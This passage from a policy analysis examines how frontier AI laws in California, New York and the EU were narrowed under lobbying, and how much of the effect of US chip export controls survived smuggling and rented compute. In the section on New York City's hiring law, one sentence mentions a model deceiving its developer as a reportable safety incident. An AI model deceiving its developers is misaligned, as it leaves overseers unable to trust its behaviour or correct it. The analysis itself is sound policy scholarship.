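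A definition can also spread from one law to another. As Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an Illinois law and a draft federal bill both match California's definition of a frontier model. A company that gets a phrase changed in one state may therefore benefit in others.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier models, by changing its definition of a covered model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of the bill from 2024. The May version covered a model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train *or* that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have covered later models that reached the same level with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation,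 lawmakers replaced that test with a cost threshold. The final bill covered a new model only if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP *and* the computing cost more than $100 million.

The cost test made no difference at first, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP already cost more than $100 million, but it would exempt more models as computing got cheaper. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million and the price halved every two years, the same run would cost $25 million after four years, and the law would cover only models that took more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027, but changing the cost figure would have required a new law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

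### How California narrowed SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, came back in 2025 with SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published an analysis titled *SB 53* in July and a second one in September, after lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The main changes were:

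| | Before the narrowing | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in annual revenue | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Other developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | No duties | A short report on each model, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
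| Updates to who is covered | By the Attorney General | By the legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee had added some of the lost provisions, the audits and the $100 million revenue test, only in July. Until then, the bill had applied to every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its revenue. The September version also restored some duties for smaller companies. A developer with $50 million in revenue would have had none under the July amendments, but now has to report serious incidents. The September changes weakened the law most for mid-sized developers. One with $300 million in revenue, for example, no longer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

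The Attorney General's loss of the power to redefine a "large developer" matters more as time passes. From 2027 the office could have changed the definition by regulation, though not to include poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier. Now the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition each year, and the legislature has to pass another bill to adopt it, which companies that opposed the first definition can lobby against.

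A less visible change narrowed the bill's coverage of cyberattacks. In July, the bill's list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. In September, an attack counted towards catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group used a model to help it do $2 billion of damage while its members directed every step, the July wording would have covered the case, but the September wording probably would not. But lawmakers widened the definition in one respect, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

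### A theft that has not hurt anyone

One change affects the reporting of stolen weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't watch for misuse or shut it down.

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model on 1 March. The developer finds out the next day, and nobody has been hurt. The July bill would have given the developer until 17 March to tell the Attorney General, but the September version doesn't require it to tell the state. If someone uses the stolen model to injure a person in November, the developer must then report the theft, but only if it learns that the model was involved.

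The bill's emergency rule doesn't fill the gap. It requires a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On the bill's wording, a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone isn't a critical safety incident, so the deadline doesn't apply. An employee who works on such risks may still warn the Attorney General, and a large developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, but neither provision guarantees that the state will hear of a theft promptly.

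The July wording was itself too broad. It covered any unauthorised access to the weights, so a developer might have had to report an engineer who opened the wrong file. Lawmakers could have excluded such cases by requiring a report only when the access increased the risk of serious harm. New York's legislature had already passed a bill that did this.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after

The New York legislature passed its frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that a governor of New York can demand changes to a bill after it has passed. The governor signs the original, and the legislature then passes an amendment with the agreed changes. No law compels the legislature to pass the amendment, but none has broken such an agreement. Governor Kathy Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way,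 more than any of her predecessors.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table compares the bill the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, the Senate's *AN ACT to amend the general business law* (2026).

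| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ FLOP with a compute cost above $100 million, or distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning by the developer |
| Developers with full duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
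| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The new wording on theft is the same as California's. New York's original requirement applied only when the theft provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", although the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated both laws, describes it as unconditional. The theft of a model able to help with weapons would probably have met that condition, giving the developer in the example above 72 hours to report it.

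Removing distilled models opens another gap. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keeps it private, and distils it into a smaller model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million, the smaller model's compute would cost $20 million, four times the original bill's $5 million threshold. Under that bill, the developer would have needed a safety protocol for the smaller model and could not have released it if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

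Under the amended act, the smaller model is not a frontier model, so the developer can release it to the public without a transparency report, however close it comes to the larger model it learned from. The larger model still counts as a frontier model, even though the public cannot use it. If the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million, it therefore has to publish a framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using that model internally.

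This clause would have done little about companies that distil their competitors' models. The original bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a company that had built one distilled model for $6 million would have been exempt anyway. The amendment mainly removed a check on large developers' own smaller models.

New York also gained some provisions. The amended act drops the $100 million cost floor, so falling computing prices will not gradually remove large models from the law's coverage, as they would have under SB 1047. It also counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and, like California's law, lowers the threshold for mass casualties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York keeps its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15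 days in California, and creates an office to oversee the law. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements. It might be able to restore some of the lost reports, though a developer could argue that it may not require what the legislature chose to leave out.

New York's penalties also depend on revenue. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that has raised billions from investors but has few customers could train one of the world's largest models, fail to report that the model had caused a death, and face none of those penalties.

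### Who lobbied, and what the record leaves out

In California, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, according to a September committee analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes to the bill. Anthropic supported the bill, and spent $200,000 on lobbying over it, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

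Much larger sums went into elections. A political fund called Leading the Future had more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It campaigned against the RAISE Act for three months and targeted Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, who was running for Congress. Meta put $65 million into two similar funds, mostly to support pro-industry candidates in California. In the weeks before Hochul's deadline for signing the bill, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent over $100,000 on online advertisements and sent text messages to New Yorkers.

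These figures do not measure what companies spent on the definitions. The two largest cover whole election campaigns. A fund can also influence a legislator without spending anything if the legislator expects it to back an opponent. Money also came from people close to the bill. In October 2025 Bores co-hosted an event, attended by AI experts and software engineers, that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with help from an investor behind Leading the Future and the head of a New York trade group that had lobbied against the act.

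The public record doesn't show who proposed the new wording in either state. Wiener did not respond to the newspaper's request for his correspondence with the industry, and legislative officials refused to release it, which California law allows. In New York, the governor and the sponsors negotiated in private. The letters legislators received give a misleading impression of the pressure on them, since 73 of the 79 supported the RAISE Act.

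The best evidence on New York comes from Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act in the state Senate. He said he felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and confirmed that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. His account makes it likely that lobbying influenced the result, but it doesn't show that Hochul would otherwise have accepted the original bill, since she may have had her own reasons to match California. A company that offers models in both states benefits from similar rules, even strict ones.

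### Requests to raise the European threshold

In June 2025, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent Germany's economics ministry a paper titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. In it, Microsoft asked for the threshold for systemic risk to rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, ideally before the duties began that August. The German parliament's lobbying register includes the paper among those the subsidiary sent to the government about the Act, in the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026).

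Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would have removed almost every model from the automatic presumption. In mid-2025, Epoch AI had estimates for 25 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and at most two of them were above 10²⁶. Microsoft argued that the lower threshold was too blunt and caught less capable models than the Act's drafters had intended.

Microsoft also asked the EU to stop counting the compute that developers use to generate synthetic data. A model with a main run of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another 0.2 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data is above the present threshold, but would be below it if only the main run counted. Developers discard much of the data they generate, and Microsoft considered it technically infeasible to work out how much compute went into the part they kept. The EU could avoid this problem without excluding the compute, by counting all of it or accepting an estimate. Microsoft itself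 wanted companies to be able to use "robust estimation methods" for compute in general.

Another of Microsoft's objections has more force, whatever the company's own interest, because the draft guidelines could have discouraged safety work. They would have added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used for the original. A small company that made a minor safety improvement to a model just under 10²⁵ FLOP could then push it over the threshold and acquire all the duties. Microsoft warned that companies might avoid such improvements as a result.

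Like Microsoft, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, in their case to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). When the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus in November 2025, CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025). The lobbying had not succeeded by April 2026.

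### When a narrower definition is justified

Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, agreed with companies that the European threshold needed revising and supported giving developers a way to contest their classification. Maldonado argues that the American threshold has no strong technical basis either. The Biden administration set it when no model had yet reached it. As more models do, their developers will have to pay for assessments and reports, even for models that pose no catastrophic risk. Maldonado acknowledges that the threshold can also miss dangerous models. She wants the federal government to write a definition based on capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly.

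Companies often know more than legislators about how developers build models, so some of their objections will be right. We can judge a change by whether it reflects a difference in risk or only changes who is covered. California's exemption for information that is already public in a similar form reflects risk, because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. New York's removal of the cost floor does too, because a model is no safer when its developer bought computing cheaply.

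The injury condition for stolen weights fails this test. A stolen copy is as dangerous before it first hurts someone as it is afterward, and a warning is most useful before. The removal of distilled models also fails, since a distilled model can keep many of the larger model's abilities. So does the revenue threshold, because a model's risk does not depend on how much its developer earned last year. Revenue does measure how easily a company can afford to comply, and officials can check it. These are good reasons to give small companies simpler duties, but not to exempt them from all penalties for hiding a death.

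Whether the European threshold should rise depends on what the Act means by systemic risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. By that standard, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 can stop being a concern, and the threshold should rise as the frontier moves. But a model that can help someone build a weapon does not lose that ability when a better one appears. If the aim is to supervise every model above a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Microsoft's request makes sense if risk is measured relative to the frontier, but under a fixed standard it would mostly change who is covered.

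The test is of little use for judging audits or fines, which affect how well a law works rather than what it covers. California's maximum fine is now $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the full duties to apply, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. With a fine that small, the law has to rely more on publicity and companies' willingness to comply than on fear of the penalty.

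A change that fails the test may still be necessary to pass the law. SB 1047 would have required safety measures and outside audits, but it had no effect because Newsom vetoed it. If a strong bill would do twice as much good as a weak one but had a 30% chance of becoming law rather than 90%, its expected benefit would be lower. With the weak bill's benefit set at 1, the expected benefit would be 0.6 for the strong bill and 0.9 for the weak one. Gounardes defended his compromise in similar terms, telling the San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the result but did not consider the matter finished.

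This calculation leaves out the effect on later laws. Hochul's office insisted on California's compromise as the model for New York, where the legislature had already passed a stronger bill. A sponsor who accepts a weak definition to pass one bill may make it harder for sponsors elsewhere to get a better definition.

### Applying a definition: New York City's hiring law

Once a definition is law, the regulated party is often the first to decide whether it applies in a given case. One example is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

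The city's rules cover a candidate-scoring tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside interviews and references can conclude that the law does not cover its software. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because it depends on how recruiters make decisions rather than on the software. Workday's proposal to regulate only "controlling" factors would give companies a similar choice.

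In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the early effects. A team of 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring its duties. The 18 audits would mean 60% compliance if 30 of the 391 employers had tools that the law covered, but only 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because the lack of an audit shows neither compliance nor a breach. A regulator with the same information could not tell whether an employer was avoiding the law legally or evading it.

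The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and nearly all the audits reported ratios above that. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

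A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that enforcement had not solved the problem. The audit covered the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. Even a working hotline would have missed many cases, because candidates who get no notice may not know they have anything to complain about.

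Frontier AI laws are less exposed to this problem in some respects. Officials can check compute and revenue against records, and only a few companies are near the thresholds. But some other terms leave the developer considerable discretion. For example, a model that deceives its developer counts as a critical safety incident in California and New York only if its conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer judges this first, using evidence the state may never see. If few reports arrive, officials will face the same uncertainty as the students in New York City.

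### Rules a firm writes for itself

A company that regulates itself writes the definitions, applies them, and can change them without lobbying anyone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a well-known example in AI. Anthropic promised to pause developing more dangerous models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

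Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act, that it was often unclear whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards on its own. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

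The argument about competitors is serious, and it would apply to any developer that expected its rivals to carry on. But Anthropic has now dropped its original promise in the situation where it was most valuable. A company with a large lead can pause without losing much, while one in a close race has strong commercial reasons to continue. A model's danger also does not depend on how far behind the next company is. Anthropic has to argue that the total risk does depend on this, because someone else would soon build a similar model with weaker safeguards. That claim is difficult to check, and Anthropic profits if people accept it.

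Outsiders can't tell how much commercial pressure contributed to the decision, but Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reasons, which allowed others to criticise it. A company that kept the promise's wording and quietly reinterpreted "adequate safeguards" would have been harder to hold to account.

The new state laws give such promises some legal weight. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and New York's amended act allows fines for a breach. But neither law sets a minimum for what the framework must promise. A developer that finds a commitment too expensive can remove it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

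## How much of a lever's effect survives adaptation

A lever that firms and states have weakened can still have a large effect. What remains depends on how much the lever would have changed without adaptation and how much of that change adaptation cancels:

net effect = gross effect × (1 − offset share)

The gross effect is the change the lever would cause if nobody adapted. The offset share is the fraction of this change that adaptation cancels. If a limit on sales would keep 100,000 chips out of a country and dealers smuggle in 30,000, the offset share is 30% and the net effect is to keep out 70,000. An offset share above 100% means that the lever backfired. The share can be negative if firms over-comply and give up trade that the rule allows.

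Investigators can look for smuggled chips, but nobody can observe a lever's gross effect, because measuring it requires a comparison with a world without the lever. Comparing China before and after the chip controls would be misleading. It had far more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than in October 2022, when the controls began, but so did the United States. We need to know how much China would have had without the controls, and any answer relies on an assumption.

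### How much smuggling gave back

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 more. It puts the smuggled chips at roughly 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power, which implies a stock of about 22 million. China's other chips therefore made up about 5.5% of the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) similarly puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips.

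Now assume that China would have held 20% of the world's stock without the controls. The rest is arithmetic on Epoch's figures, not a finding of Epoch's:

China's stock without controls = 20% × 22 million = 4.4 million

removed before smuggling = 4.4 million − 1.2 million = 3.2 million

offset share of smuggling = 0.66 million / 3.2 million ≈ 21%

On these numbers, the controls still kept about 2.5 million H100-equivalents from China. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed shares. The last column uses the bounds of Epoch's 90% interval for smuggling, 290,000 and 1.6 million.

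| Assumed share without controls | Removed before smuggling | Offset share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 million | 66% | 29% to 160% |
| 16% | 2.3 million | 28% | 13% to 69% |
| 20% | 3.2 million | 21% | 9% to 50% |
| 25% | 4.3 million | 15% | 7% to 37% |

The estimated effect of the controls depends about as much on the share of the world's chips China is assumed to have had without them as on the uncertainty over smuggling. China already had about 8.5% of the world's stock, including smuggled chips, so assuming a share of 10% means assuming that the controls made little difference.

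Nvidia's sales provide some evidence for a higher share. In November 2023 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that China and other affected destinations had consistently contributed about 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. But Nvidia is only part of the market. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out that Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them, so 26% of Nvidia's revenue would be only 16% of the revenue of all American AI chip makers. Adding China's own chips, about 4% of the world's stock, would bring the total back to roughly 20%, or somewhat less if China would have made fewer chips without the controls.

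The share might also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the controls. Kyle Chan noted in written testimony to a House committee that Chinese AI companies have far less access to capital than their American peers. They might not have kept up with American spending even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any of its chips.

The calculation also assumes that the chips China did not get went to other buyers. If Nvidia would instead have produced extra chips for China, a 20% share would have been about 5 million H100-equivalents, and the offset share would be about 17%.

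The Institute for Progress, which opposes selling advanced chips to China, compared the projected effects in 2026 of banning exports and of allowing sales of the B30A, a weakened version of Nvidia's best chip at the time. It assumed that under a ban China would smuggle computing power equal to 276,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. If the United States allowed sales, it projected, China would buy the equivalent of about 1.13 million B300s. Smuggling would therefore replace about 24% of the computing power the ban withheld. This is close to 21%, but it is weak support because the institute's smuggling figure comes from the CNAS estimate that Epoch also used.

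The same projections show that the offset share depends on what we measure. The institute calculated how many times as much new computing power the United States would get as China:

| Scenario for 2026 | China's new computing power, in B300-equivalents | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 167,000 | 31 times |
| Ban, with smuggling | 443,000 | 11.7 times |
| B30A sales allowed | about 1.3 million | 4.0 times |

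A perfectly enforced ban would raise the American advantage over China from 4 times to 31 times, and smuggling would undo 71% of that increase. The ratio falls so sharply because China would have very few chips under a perfectly enforced ban. Smuggling therefore undoes most of the policy's effect if the goal is to widen the American advantage, but if the goal is to limit what China can train, the better measure is the number of chips withheld, which smuggling reduces by about a quarter.

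### Rented chips and home-made chips

The calculation leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also treats Chinese production as if it would have been the same without the controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source separately, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
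| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk had confirmed counts for only a few sites and multiplied its total to allow for others. In one large confirmed deal, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), or about 37,500 H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's conversion rate.

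The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. But the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other, so their distance from China should matter little.

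Adding the rented chips to the smuggled ones raises the offset share from 21% to 53%, if China would otherwise have held 20%. The 53% is probably too high, since Chinese companies would have rented some chips abroad even without controls, just as American developers rent theirs from cloud firms.

Much of the rest is adaptation too. About 400,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents that China imported legally were in chips such as the A800 and the H20, which Nvidia and AMD sold because the controls barred their better chips. If we count all of these, all Chinese production, all rented chips and Epoch's figure for smuggling as responses to the controls, the total is about 3.0 million H100-equivalents. Without these responses, the controls would have removed about 4.3 million, so the offset share would be 69%.

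Even this count, which deliberately overstates adaptation, leaves almost a third of the effect. By the same count, China would have about 3.05 million H100-equivalents from all sources, or 14% of the world's stock. The controls reduced the computing available to China only if it would otherwise have had more than that, including rented chips.

### Does adaptation make a lever useless?

People sometimes dismiss a lever because the regulated parties will find a way around it. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

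1. The regulated parties respond to the lever.
2. Responding costs them less than complying.
3. The response restores what the lever removed.
4. The regulator does not answer.

If all four are true, the lever has no lasting effect. The evidence for them varies a lot from one lever to another.

Chip sellers and buyers clearly responded to the export controls, and Nvidia offered the A800 only a month later. Nobody has documented a developer training a smaller model to avoid the duties that compute thresholds trigger. Companies did lobby over the definitions in the laws that set those thresholds, so a lever can provoke a different response from the one its critics predict.

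A Chinese developer that complied fully with the chip controls would have to do without the best chips, so it will pay a great deal for smuggled ones. That higher price is part of the controls' effect that survives adaptation. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times their original price. At those prices, a buyer with a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many. In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, Leland Miller of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, attributed the Super Micro case to "enormous desperation" for advanced chips. That counts against some American firms' argument that China had comparable technology of its own.

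Developers often have more reason to comply with a compute threshold than to avoid it. In the notch model, a developer far above the threshold loses more by shrinking its AI model to get below it than by complying, unless it has a cheap substitute for training compute.

Nvidia's first generation of chips for China restored much more of its sales than the second. Most of the quarters Kress described came after the first controls of October 2022, when Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800. China and the other affected destinations continued to provide at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue, so the 2022 rule can't have reduced sales much. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" after the rule of October 2023. Orders placed ahead of that rule may have exaggerated the drop, but the H20, the redesigned chip that followed, also had far less processing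 power than the chips it replaced.

Chinese chip production has replaced less of the supply lost to export controls than its growth suggests. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, calls the controls a "catalyst" for China's chip industry. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

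A developer can also regain capability without replacing the chips it lost. Chan reports that Chinese companies turned to designs that use only part of a model for each token. An offset share measured in chips doesn't count these gains. But American developers can also adopt published methods, so these methods raise both countries' capabilities more than they narrow the gap between them.

The Commerce Department took about a year to restrict the A800 and H800 chips, more than a year to restrict the H20, and four years to restrict rented chips. After Huawei had obtained millions of dies from TSMC, a new American rule required chip makers to check their customers more carefully. The Institute for Progress thinks the rule makes it harder to obtain dies this way again.

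Closing a loophole late still helps when computing power is growing fast. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought A800s and H800s with the combined capacity of about 155,000 H100s before the Commerce Department closed the gap. That was a large amount in 2023, but only about 13% of the capacity China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025. If the rule had not changed, Nvidia could have kept selling China newer chips with slow chip-to-chip links.

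But governments can also respond by relaxing their measures or leaving them unchanged. The United States later allowed sales of the H200, and California's legislature removed the Attorney General's power to update its definition. The European threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP while training methods have changed.

The argument is closest to right about the first year of the chip controls, when Nvidia could sell chips with undiminished processing power and the regulator had not yet reacted. It is wrong as a general claim about levers, because a regulated party's response may offset only part of a lever's effect, and the party takes losses while it responds.

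### Delay and shortage

When computing power is growing quickly, we can express a reduction as a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(computing power without the lever / computing power with it)

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months. If China's stock would have grown at that pace without export controls, reaching 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, then the 1.2 million it imported legally or made would leave it about 17 months behind. Adding the smuggled chips cuts the delay to about 11 months. Smuggling thus shortened the delay by about a third, although it made up only about a fifth of the shortfall in chips.

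Distillation and better methods can make up some of an 11-month delay in computing power, and most estimates put Chinese models less than 11 months behind. The value of the delay depends on what governments and developers do with the time. It helps if they prepare defences against a dangerous capability, but a lever that only delays can't keep that capability from China for good.

Chinese companies' treatment of their own customers suggests that the shortage is real. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that domestic demand for AI computing power rose 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply rose 128%, according to Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026). If supply had matched demand a year earlier, it would now cover only 44% of it. In January, Z.ai cut sales of its programming plan to a fifth of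 their earlier level, and then raised prices, Caixin (2026) reported. DeepSeek's service failed for nearly 12 hours in late March. Between April and July, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba paused or limited new subscriptions for individual users.

These companies were turning away paying customers, which they had no reason to do for show. Their executives' statements are weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that in January 2026 some of them cited limited computing capacity and American controls as major obstacles, and described American infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger. Epoch estimates from customs data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The executives may have been comparing individual companies. They may also have been lobbying Beijing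 to let them buy Nvidia's chips, as an analyst suggested in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

The controls caused only part of the shortage. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply worldwide, and China's supply more than doubled in a year, so the surge in demand explains much of the shortage in 2026. But Fortune (2024) described Chinese firms rationing their AI services for lack of chips as early as June 2024. The controls help explain why the shortage lasted and why the companies couldn't order more of the best chips.

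Companies have also learned to live with the scarcity of chips. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* called the scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The report added that developers were also spending engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Counts of chips don't include this loss, since engineers who are making a model run on Huawei's hardware aren't improving the model.

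### When several levers help

Governments rarely rely on one lever, and a second can make up for the first one's weaknesses if a response to one leaves the other intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would gain $15 million by escaping two levers and nothing by escaping only one. If it needs a separate $10 million method for each, escaping both costs $20 million, so it will comply. If one $10 million method defeats both, it will adapt, and the second lever adds no protection.

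The controls on memory and lithography machines are an example of levers that support each other. The memory ban limits how many AI chips Huawei can make, and the lithography controls limit how powerful each chip can be. Smuggling memory gets around the ban but not the lithography controls. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese firms could supply it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

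The balance between these two limits should also change. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Some of that growth will come from Nvidia's own progress, but the lithography controls make it harder for Huawei to keep up.

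One response can weaken several levers. Distillation weakens both compute thresholds and chip controls because the distiller uses what another company's model learned on another company's chips. Generating the 150 million answers in the earlier example and training the student model on them would add less than 4% to the compute needed to train a base model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The total would stay well below the EU threshold, and only about half of the extra compute would have to run on the distiller's own chips.

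Tightening both levers would therefore do little about distillation itself. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover the student, but only because training its base model already took more compute than that, and fewer chips would mainly slow the base model's training. Identity checks and limits on access to the teacher would add more protection, because a distiller has to defeat them separately. But a distiller can avoid both by switching to a less protected teacher.

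A developer that replaces training with inference weakens the European, Californian and New York thresholds, because none of them counts inference. Chip controls are still useful against this response, because the developer needs more chips for every request it serves.

Levers can also share non-technical weaknesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on chips, memory and manufacturing equipment, so a shortage of inspectors would weaken all of them. China can also bargain over them together. It can ask for relief from both the processor and memory controls in return for the same shipment of rare earths, whereas a smuggler needs different contacts and routes for each product.

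## Why advocates may treat the regulated party as passive

Advocates who treat the regulated party as passive predict a measure's effect by assuming that party won't change its behaviour. Robert Lucas criticised economists for this assumption, and in AI governance it would lead people to expect too much from chip controls and compute thresholds. But most of the officials and researchers who argued for these measures in detail did expect firms and states to respond. They more often misjudged which response would come and how large it would be.

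### What supporters of the chip controls expected

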